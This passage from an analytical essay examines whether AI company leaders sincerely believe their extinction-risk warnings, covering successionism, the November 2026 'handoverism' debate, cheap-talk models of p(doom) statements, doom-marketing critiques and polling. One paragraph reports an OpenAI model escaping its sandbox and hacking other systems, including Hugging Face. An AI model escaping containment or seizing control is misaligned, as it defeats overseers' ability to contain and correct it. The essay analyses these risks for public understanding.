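Musk was under oath, but he was also the plaintiff, and it helped his case to say he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from Google. A second witness, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, supports part of his story. Tegmark wrote in the book *Life 3.0* that Page argued at Musk's birthday party in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Landymore repeats the passage in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, taking it from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. Only Musk says Page accepted extinction. Tegmark's version is milder, because someone can welcome digital life and still expect people to live alongside it.

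Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he describes AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Price that if people were really "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", then "I think it would be OK". Someone could accept that conditional statement while denying that humans hold the universe back. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that people should not resist the rise of AI, and that AI systems might eventually assert their place as our "successors". It seems fair to call him a successionist. Landymore pointed out that Sutton was not running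 a big technology company, but he has since become a founder of a start-up called Oak Lab, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

It is hard to say how many people agree with him. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, told Price that the believers are few but "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier named none of them in the quoted remarks, so his claim is closer to rumor than to evidence about any particular leader.

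Musk's own position is easier to establish. He called Page's answer insane, so he evidently wants humans to survive, but he doesn't expect them to stay in charge. In court he compared advanced AI to a "very smart child" whom parents cannot control once it grows up, though they can teach it honesty and other values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He has also said that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", which may live very well but whose owners decide whether they breed. He backs technology that would link brains to computers to keep humans competitive.

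A different problem is that when Altman talks about people surviving, he may include people who are partly software, if a critic's account of his views is right. The account comes from *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) by the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future. According to Torres, Altman has argued that "we" will "survive" superintelligence only if we "merge" with machines, and has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitized if he dies too soon. Torres quotes only single words, so the summary is Torres's rather than Altman's. Torres does not think Altman is a successionist.

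Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, challenges an assumption behind much successionist thinking, that AI systems could have lives that matter for their own sake. In a blog post excerpted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he wrote that AIs feel nothing, and that this "is how they must remain" if humanity is to flourish. If he is right, a world of AI systems without people would have nobody to enjoy it. But the facts are disputed. In the same feature, Henry Shevlin, Google DeepMind's in-house philosopher, expected many researchers to start treating AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Suleyman's "must" suggests he would want to prevent conscious AI even if it were possible, but he doesn't say there what people should do if it arrived anyway.

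### The argument over handing control to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly debated a milder possibility, in which humans live on but AI makes the important decisions. People in the industry call support for this "handoverism". On November 18, Altman called giving AI control a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Four days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, published an essay warning that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to steer AI. He also wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

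Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on November 25 that their remarks targeted a view common inside that company. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said that some employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases thought it should. Mills also mentioned an old company slide describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box" and several remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He had also said, as Mills acknowledged, that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

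Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd to suggest" he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said Mills's report confused letting AI govern society, which he opposes, with letting it complete a job such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control without building anything substantially different.

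People who follow Amodei closely disagree about whether to believe his denial that he supports AI handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record and suspected that OpenAI was behind the criticism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and more so from what other Anthropic leaders have said. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, observed that his reply did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

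His distinction covers most of those remarks, since driving and medicine are jobs. It doesn't cover the imagined economy, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered that economy as one possibility and added that the AI systems' judgments might derive from human values. Doing tasks and governing can also overlap. An AI system that allocates hospital beds, sets credit limits and picks research projects would be completing tasks, but it would also hold a good deal of a government's power. Still, Amodei did answer the hardest version of the question, saying he would keep humans in charge even if AI governed better.

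The three men's stated positions are therefore close. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) distinguishes their subjects: Altman was talking about the choice to keep authority, Wang about the ability to keep it, and Amodei about where a delegated task turns into political power. A leader can make the right choice and still be unable to carry it out. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to stay in control but, by Mowshowitz's account, believes they will quickly lose it on the current path. Mowshowitz concludes that most AI leaders have no better plan than a handover, though they know people don't want one.

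### "Rather never build"

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the clearest ranking of outcomes that any frontier AI developer's leaders had offered in this exchange. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in any way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and they thought every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they give human control as their reason both for continuing to build AI and for limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

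Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the call for limits did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of a leading AI company wished somebody would slow AI down.

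Altman and Brockman's ranking compares two certain outcomes, a world without superintelligence and a world where humans have lost control to it. Developers actually choose whether to risk losing control. Someone who sincerely prefers no superintelligence to a loss of control might still accept a 1% or 20% risk of that loss for the sake of what superintelligence could do. It is also unclear whether a company that builds superintelligence with a 10% chance of losing control has built it "in a way that surrenders" control. If the phrase applies only when control is actually lost, the commitment rules out very little in advance.

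The statement is also about control, which implies that the two men want people to exist, since people must exist to be in control. But it leaves open which people, and whether they must be biological.

### Whether building shows what a builder wants

Critics often skip the words and look at the conduct. If someone believes that AI might kill everyone and builds it anyway, they can't mind very much. A little arithmetic gives this argument its best case. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, B the benefit if all goes well, and L the loss if it doesn't, with both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Building is worthwhile on average if

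(1 − p)B > pL.

At p = 25%, this requires 0.75B to exceed 0.25L, so L must be less than 3B. Someone who builds at those odds treats the end of humanity as less than three times as bad as success would be good. At 10%, the limit is nine times. Anyone who thinks no benefit could outweigh extinction would not build at any p above zero.

But this assumes that if the builder stays out, nobody builds. Suppose instead that rivals will go ahead regardless, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and that a careful newcomer could lower it to 25%. The newcomer's options are worth:

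- Staying out: 0.70B − 0.30L
- Joining: 0.75B − 0.25L

Joining is better by 0.05(B + L), which is positive however large L is. The more someone dreads extinction, the stronger their reason to join. Someone indifferent to extinction, with L at zero, also joins. On these numbers, the only person who would stay out is a successionist who prefers replacement to a thriving human future, because joining makes replacement less likely.

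The decision to build is therefore almost no evidence of what a builder wants, provided the builder really believes that joining lowers the risk. If joining speeds up the race and raises the risk from 30% to 32%, a person who fears extinction should stay away unless they also want money or fame. Amodei's case therefore depends mostly on his claim that Anthropic lowers the risk on balance. But anyone who trusts themselves more than their competitors can make the same claim, as Musk and Altman did when they founded OpenAI in 2015 to be safer than Google and Facebook.

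Some people building AI don't believe they have a choice about handing control to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". His greatest fear was that everyone would die. He is anonymous and Teslo is the only source, but it is coherent to expect a handover, not want one, and still help build the systems that would make it possible.

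When a leader chooses to build superintelligence reveals more than the decision to build it, at least if that leader could get everyone to wait. Suppose that a worldwide delay would cut the risk of extinction from 25% to 10%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 1.2 billion lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so even if superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a delay of less than 20 years would save more lives than it lost. A leader who accepted those numbers and could bring about such a delay but refused would have to care about something besides the lives of people now alive. No single chief executive has that power, so it is important to ask what they would do if their rivals stopped.

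### "Humanity" and "control"

Asking a leader directly is harder than it looks, because both of the obvious words have more than one meaning.

Journalists use the term "successionism" for the view that AI systems should take over from us as a new kind of being. Torres objects that this usage hides a larger group who reject that view but want our species to give way to "posthumans", meaning uploaded minds or radically altered people who descend from us. Members of this group can truthfully say that they want humanity to survive, because they include posthumans in "humanity". Torres distinguishes a "replacement view", in which ordinary humans disappear, from a "coexistence view", in which they live on beside their successors, and considers coexistence implausible because ordinary people would be of no use to posthumans and would consume resources that posthumans wanted.

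That last step is weaker than the rest. People keep plenty of things that are of no use to them, and a society can protect those who contribute nothing to its economy. Amodei wrote that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks. Torres also goes beyond the quoted sentence by presenting transcendence as the ultimate goal, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. The point about the word "humanity" holds even if Torres is wrong about Amodei. Two experts in Fortune's feature show how much its meaning can vary. The futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks that extending our minds with machines is what humans do. The philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If everyone alive uploaded themselves, Kurzweil could call it the next stage of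 humanity, while Schneider might say that everyone had died without anyone noticing.

The word "control" causes a different confusion, because humans could lose control and still survive. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) groups predictions of extinction with predictions that AI will permanently subjugate a surviving humanity. That makes sense for judging how bad the future might be, but it can mislead a listener who wants to know whether people will be alive. Musk's Labradors and the citizens of the benevolent AI state that Teslo's acquaintance expected all survive without being in control.

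The phrase "human control" also doesn't specify which humans have control. Amadori and colleagues warn that a small group in command of a superintelligence could free itself from democratic checks. Even a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would satisfy a literal reading of "people remain in control". Amodei's phrase "legitimate democratic processes" rules this out.

A leader can also condemn a deliberate surrender of control to AI without saying anything about gradual drift. People could come to depend on AI systems, one convenience at a time, until switching them off would be unthinkable, without ever voting to hand over power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a future in which "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Sutton might answer that humans have no control to lose. The podcaster Daniel Faggella titled an interview with him "Humanity Never Had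 Control in the First Place". No person or government has ever steered the whole of history, but people have been able to overthrow rulers and repeal laws, and loss of control would mean that they no longer could.

### Questions that would separate the positions

"Do you want humanity to survive?" is a poor question, since nearly everyone can say yes and mean what they like by it. These five leave less room:

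1. Suppose AI systems flourish for a million years after the last human dies, and no uploaded or altered human exists either. Would that be worse than never building superintelligence?
2. Suppose the only people left are uploads or heavily altered descendants. Has humanity survived, and would it matter whether those who refused to change had been free to live on?
3. Suppose everyone lives well under an AI system that no human can overrule or replace. Would you accept that if it governed better than any elected government?
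4. If every rival verifiably stopped, would you stop too, and what would have to be true before you started again?
5. If nobody else were building, what is the highest chance of human extinction you would accept in order to get superintelligence?

The first four questions distinguish between people who would otherwise give the same answer. The table shows the most natural reply from someone holding each position.

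| Position | Only AI remains | Only uploads or altered descendants remain | People live well under AI they cannot overrule | Stop if all rivals stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should replace humanity | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, perhaps as a stage | Probably not |
| Humanity should become posthuman | Bad | Acceptable | Varies | Varies |
| A benevolent AI should rule | Bad | Varies | Acceptable | Varies |
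| Humans should rule, but rivals force us to build | Bad | Varies | Bad, though better than extinction | Yes |

The fifth question measures how bad a leader thinks extinction would be relative to the benefit. By the same arithmetic as before, someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of extinction is treating the loss as 99 times the benefit. If that person also gives a p(doom) of 20% and keeps building, only the behavior of rivals can explain it, and the answer to the fourth question should be yes. If a leader would accept 20% even with no rivals, that is much more important to know than any forecast.

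Leaders will often dodge the question of whether humans should remain. Peter Thiel's long pause when Ross Douthat asked him about human survival convinced many people that he didn't care. World News Group's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* offers a kinder explanation. Thiel believes that excessive fear of disasters, including AI disasters, could bring a tyrant to power by making people trade freedom for safety, so he may have hesitated to endorse survival as a goal without conditions. A person who has thought hard about mind uploading might also pause because the question is ambiguous.

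To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5% of technology leaders are successionists, and 60% of successionists and 15% of everyone else would hesitate at Douthat's question. Out of 1,000 leaders, 30 successionists and about 143 others would hesitate. A leader who hesitates would then have a 17% chance of being a successionist, up from 5%, but about five out of six of those who hesitate would want humans to go on.

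Evasion is more informative when the question is precise. A leader who won't say whether a future without any humans or human descendants would be bad can't claim that the word "humanity" was unclear. The refusal would suggest that an honest answer would hurt the leader's standing with voters, staff or investors, or that the leader has no settled view, and someone who is building superintelligence ought to have one. But it wouldn't show which answer the leader was withholding. A prompt yes proves little, because a successionist who wanted to avoid a scandal would say it just as quickly. Sutton's remarks are more convincing than most reassurances because a man who only wanted to please the public would not have made them.

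## Why leaders may overstate or understate the risk

When an AI leader states a p(doom), listeners know that the leader has something to gain from their reaction, so they have to guess how much the leader has overstated or understated the risk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a well-informed speaker can convey to a listener whose interests differ slightly from the speaker's. The theory applies to most of what leaders have said about extinction, because it covers "cheap talk", meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, that nobody can check and that bind no one.

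### How much a biased speaker can convey

In a simple version of the theory, a speaker knows the risk, while a listener knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker could be an AI leader with a private p(doom), and the listener a legislator deciding how strictly to regulate. After hearing the speaker, the listener acts on a best estimate of the risk. The speaker wants the listener to act as if the risk were higher than it is by an amount b, and the listener knows this.

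Suppose b is 0.1, so that a leader who believes the risk is 20% wants the legislator to act as if it were 30%. If the legislator took numbers at face value, the leader would say 30%. If the legislator expected this and subtracted ten points, the leader would say 40%. Each correction gives the leader a reason to exaggerate more, so the legislator can't infer the leader's exact belief from the number stated.

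Vaguer statements can still work. Suppose the leader says only whether the risk is below or above some cutoff, t. The legislator then acts on the middle of the range, which is t/2 for "below" and (1 + t)/2 for "above". A leader whose estimate is exactly t must find the two statements equally good, because otherwise leaders just on one side of the cutoff would switch statements. That leader wants the legislator to act on t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

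t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 30%. The legislator acts on 15% after hearing "below 30%" and on 65% after hearing "above 30%". A leader whose estimate is exactly 30% wants the legislator to act on 40%, which is 25 points from both 15% and 65%. A leader whose estimate is 29% wants the legislator to act on 39%, which is slightly closer to 15%, and so truthfully reports "below 30%".

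The legislator can't believe more than two different messages from this leader. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, derives the general rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 0.1, three ranges would need widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if w is zero. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff between the two ranges falls to zero, and nothing the leader says can move the legislator from the starting estimate of 50%.

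If a leader instead wants the risk to look ten points lower than they believe it is, the believable statements are "below 70%" and "above 70%". The legislator acts on the midpoint of the stated range, either 35% or 85%. A leader who believes the risk is exactly 70% wants the legislator to act on 60%, which is again 25 points from either. A warning therefore narrows the risk to a 30-point range when it comes from someone who profits if the risk looks low, but only to a 70-point range when it comes from someone who profits if it looks high.

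These cutoffs depend on treating every level of risk as equally likely at the start, and they would differ for a legislator who thinks anything above 20% is fanciful. Real leaders don't know the true risk, so they can reveal at most their own estimate. Many people also dislike lying, even when nobody can catch them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and information that a speaker can withhold but not fake at the other. A leader with some scruples falls in between and may be able to convey more than the simple version allows.

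A leader's ranking of two risks is easier to believe than their estimate of how large either one is. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller has no reason to lie about which one is better, and an honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a leader who wants legislators to feel a certain amount of alarm, and doesn't care which risk causes it, has no reason to lie about whether terrorists or loss of control is the bigger danger. But companies often do care which risk causes the alarm. For example, a developer that keeps its models on its own servers gains if legislators worry most about models that anyone can download.

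### One statement, several audiences

AI leaders rarely speak to legislators alone. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less. With invented numbers, suppose a leader gains or loses the following by convincing people that the risk is high rather than low:

| Audience | If the risk really is high | If the risk really is low |
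|---|---|---|
| Legislators | +3 | +1 |
| Investors | −1 | −3 |
| Both at once | +2 | −2 |

This leader would always call the risk high in private with legislators and low in private with investors, so neither group would learn anything. In public, exaggerating to sway one group would hurt the leader with the other, so the leader does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline" and give the example of a firm that wants its bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

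What a leader says in public depends on how much is at stake with each audience. Suppose a leader would be honest with officials in private, because both want the danger handled properly, but would lose far more by frightening investors than they would gain from good policy. That leader will always call the risk low in public, so officials won't learn what they could have learned in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and suspect that public treaty negotiations would suffer from it. It would also explain the behavior Coxon alleges, that executives choose sensible words for the press and express fear in private, without assuming that those executives are unusually dishonest.

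Sometimes a speaker does best by staying vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, each of whom will stay at the firm if they have a decent chance of getting it. If the boss reveals the choice, the losing candidate leaves. An AI leader who says only that the technology brings great benefits and serious risks may similarly keep both the investors who would pull out over a 30% p(doom) and the safety researchers who would quit if the leader called the danger trivial.

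The general idea has some experimental support. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* found that when people played such games in a laboratory, adding a second audience changed how the speaker and the first audience communicated.

### Why silence does not reveal the worst

Altman and Hassabis decline to give a number for the risk. An argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, suggests that such silence signals a high number if leaders can prove their estimates. Suppose five companies privately put the risk from their own systems at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each can prove its figure. The 10% company publishes its proof to stand out. Outsiders now assume an average of 35% for the four silent companies, so the 20% company gains by publishing too. That raises the average for the remaining three to 40%, and the 30% company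 follows. The 40% company then publishes for the same reason, and outsiders can infer that the one company still silent has the highest figure.

This argument works only because the companies can prove their figures. If they couldn't, the 50% company would also say 10%, and the first step would fail. Nobody can prove a belief, so a leader's refusal to state a p(doom) doesn't show that the number is high. But a company can prove what a safety test found, so silence about a particular test is more suspicious.

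The argument also works only if outsiders know that the company has an estimate. Hassabis may really have none. If some leaders stay quiet because they don't know and others because they are frightened, outsiders can't tell the two groups apart.

A speaker who isn't sure who is listening may withhold even provable facts. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the economists Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain that a firm takes a risk by disclosing when its audience could be either an investor or a regulator, and that the risk is greatest for firms with extreme information. Cautious firms at both extremes therefore keep quiet, while those in the middle disclose. Bond and Zeng cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings, and that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings don't disclose them. An AI leader who won't give a number could therefore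 have a very high p(doom), which would alarm investors, or a very low one, which would alienate colleagues who joined to prevent a catastrophe.

### The charge of doom marketing

In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic, then worth $965 billion, suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so capable that they are dangerous.

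In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real and argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". Investors have put enormous sums into AI, and those bets pay off only if people use it for nearly everything. A technology that could end civilization, Serazio writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the word "criti-hype" to such warnings. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

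Investors can have a financial reason to pay more for a company whose product might kill them. Suppose they value a company at $1 trillion if AI is an ordinary office tool and at $3 trillion if it can do almost any job. A leader persuades them that it can do almost any job and has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The shares are worthless if everyone dies, so the company is now worth 0.9 × $3 trillion = $2.7 trillion. A government shutdown would be a bigger threat to the share price, because investors would live to bear the loss. On these numbers, the warning no longer raises the company's value once it creates a 63% chance that governments close the business.

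Warnings may help with hiring too. A researcher who fears AI will prefer to work among people who take the danger seriously.

Critics also charge that AI leaders overstate the risk to get rules that favor their companies. If the public comes to believe that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, governments may let only a few large companies build it. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, considers extinction a less immediate danger than the people building AI deciding how governments regulate it. That could happen even if every warning is sincere. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. Either they didn't want regulation, or they wanted only regulation they had helped write.

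Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders' warnings are older than their companies. In October 2013, Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence at length with Yudkowsky and others, when OpenAI did not yet exist and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI developers to avert an arms race. According to Hedley, Brockman kept coming back to how to raise more money and win. If the story is accurate, concern about catastrophe competed with commercial aims inside the company, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the concern was invented for commercial reasons.

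Alexander also points to people with no AI company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, and Bengio, who had never worked for a major AI company, began warning about it that year too. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with them, isn't worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs an AI company.

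These replies refute the claim that companies made the danger up, but leaders could still be exaggerating their estimates. Someone who sincerely put the risk at 10% in 2013 could say 20% today because the higher number gets more attention. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "PR stunt" story was "demonstrably false", but added that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products, according to openparliament.ca.

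AI companies' advertising is also some evidence against the charge that leaders talk about extinction to sell their products. Serazio studied more than 70 recent commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The companies encourage viewers to use AI to organize a book club or help a child write a fan letter. If the threat of extinction attracted customers, at least one company would presumably have used it in a television commercial.

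A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that even if chief executives exploit talk of danger, anyone who wants to know whether superintelligence would kill us has to study the technology. Seymour does address the technology, arguing that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, though a system without goals can still do harm, as when a miswired thermostat overheats a house. But motive does matter to anyone who treats a leader's p(doom) as evidence. Someone who can't assess the technical arguments and relies on Amodei's judgment has good reason to ask what Amodei gains.

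### Reasons to play the danger down

An AI company's best sales message is that its product is immensely powerful and completely under control. Leaders promoting their products therefore have a reason to exaggerate what AI can do, but a much weaker reason to exaggerate the chance that it will kill people. A leader who wants to profit from fear would do better to warn about future AI or a competitor's AI than about the company's current products.

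Leaders have several reasons to understate the risk of extinction. A high public estimate invites regulation, and lawyers for people harmed by an AI system can quote it against the company. It may also lead employees to ask why they are helping to build AI, and it might scare off investors who expect governments to act on it. However, a company that sells shares to the public has a legal reason to disclose risks in its prospectus.

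There is some evidence that fear of regulation leads people to play down the risk. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Most heads of the largest technology companies have sided with Zuckerberg. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Huang has gained as much as anyone from enthusiasm for AI, and evidently doesn't think he needs warnings of doom to sell it. These men may believe what they say, but the fact that so few of the largest companies warn of extinction is some evidence against the idea that such warnings are good for business.

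Altman's statements show how much the audience can matter. In 2023 he told StrictlyVC, a podcast about venture capital, that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Yudkowsky and Soares point out that extinction wasn't among the concerns he listed at the Senate hearing that May. According to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, he told senators only that the technology could go "quite wrong". Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. His opinion could have changed by 2024, but it probably didn't change twice in the spring of 2023. He was blunter with venture capitalists than with the people who could regulate him, which fits understatement better than a plan to frighten legislators into protecting OpenAI.

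Amodei's estimate of catastrophic risk stayed at 10% to 25% from 2023 to 2026, while Anthropic grew into one of the most valuable companies in the world. If he had been adjusting the figure to suit his interests, it would probably have changed. But repeating a public estimate is also easier than changing it, because leaders know that reporters will give a new number a lot of attention.

Listeners often don't know which way a particular leader leans, and in the cheap-talk model this uncertainty makes their estimates slightly more accurate. Suppose half of all leaders want the risk to look ten points higher, half want it to look ten points lower, and each says either "low" or "high". Those who exaggerate switch to "high" at 40% and those who understate switch at 60%, so listeners act on an estimate of 26% after "low" and 74% after "high". Their average squared error is 0.026, compared with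 0.031 when they know that the leader exaggerates by ten points. The error is smaller because both cutoffs are closer to 50% than the cutoff under a known bias.

### What warnings do to the public

In a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults, only 26% thought that AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). About two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters. 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development.

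Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can believe a warning from someone they distrust, especially if it seems to go against the speaker's interests or if they have heard it elsewhere. The poll also shows that warnings of catastrophe work poorly as consumer marketing. Among respondents, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure that had barely changed since March, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

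Polls can't show whether the leaders' warnings caused these fears. The consulting firm Engagious came closer to testing this in the summer of 2026 with dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. The first script told conservatives and liberals that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script cited a real incident instead of the three men. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and the risk that had seemed like conjecture in the first round now seemed real.

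Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Focus groups are also small. But the result makes sense, because outsiders can check an incident but not a leader's belief. The participants were equally unmoved by optimism, and didn't believe many of the miraculous claims about health, food and the economy in a script arguing against regulation.

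Warning of extinction is also a weak way to get people to act. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. A company that wanted to build public demand for regulation would do better to warn about job losses.

Critics also accuse leaders of talking about extinction to distract people from the harm that AI does now. The best evidence about individuals suggests that such talk doesn't distract them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews the wider debate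 and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to present-day problems has held steady or grown. Neither finding rules out that legislators with limited time, or foundations with limited money, neglect one problem for the other.

People already interested in AI risk can end up with very high estimates of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded. They had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

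Warnings have not driven investors away so far. Anthropic's expected valuation rose steeply in the three months after it called for a slowdown. That doesn't show that warnings attract investors, because AI companies were growing quickly and there were plenty of other reasons to buy. Investors may also have doubted that anyone would slow down.

### Believing what is convenient

Leaders might also be both sincere and biased. Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and thinks the belief itself becomes a reason to build AI, because if AI is terribly dangerous, conscientious people had better build it before others do.

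A founder can come to hold a convenient belief about the risk without intending to deceive anyone. An intermediate p(doom) makes the work of a company devoted to safety both important and defensible, whereas the work would be pointless if the figure were near zero and deeply wrong to pursue if it were near 100%. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% falls in that convenient range, though forecasters with no company to defend have given similar figures for catastrophes of that size. Selection could produce the same pattern without self-deception, because people who think the danger is imaginary rarely join a company founded to reduce it, and people who think the company is making things worse tend to leave. For LeCun or Huang, the convenient belief would be that there is nothing to fear.

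Self-deception is harder for listeners to correct for than lying. In the cheap-talk model, the speaker knows the truth and distorts it, so a listener who understands the speaker's interests can recover part of the truth. A leader who has convinced himself of a wrong risk estimate will report it honestly, and may even make sacrifices that prove his sincerity but don't make the estimate more accurate.

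One useful check is whether a person's estimate changes when their interests do. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit and later, as Alexander recounts, put the chance of doom shortly after AI systems reach human level at 50/50. He gave his coin-flip estimate in November 2026, after joining OpenAI's board. Joining apparently didn't make him more optimistic, although the two estimates cover different events and conditions.

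## Comparing statements with costs borne, promises kept and private documents

An AI leader risks little by talking about extinction, but holding back a finished model loses sales, and lying under oath can lead to prison. Listeners can use consequences like these to tell sincere leaders from insincere ones, as long as insincere leaders would find them harder to bear.

### When a pledge is believable

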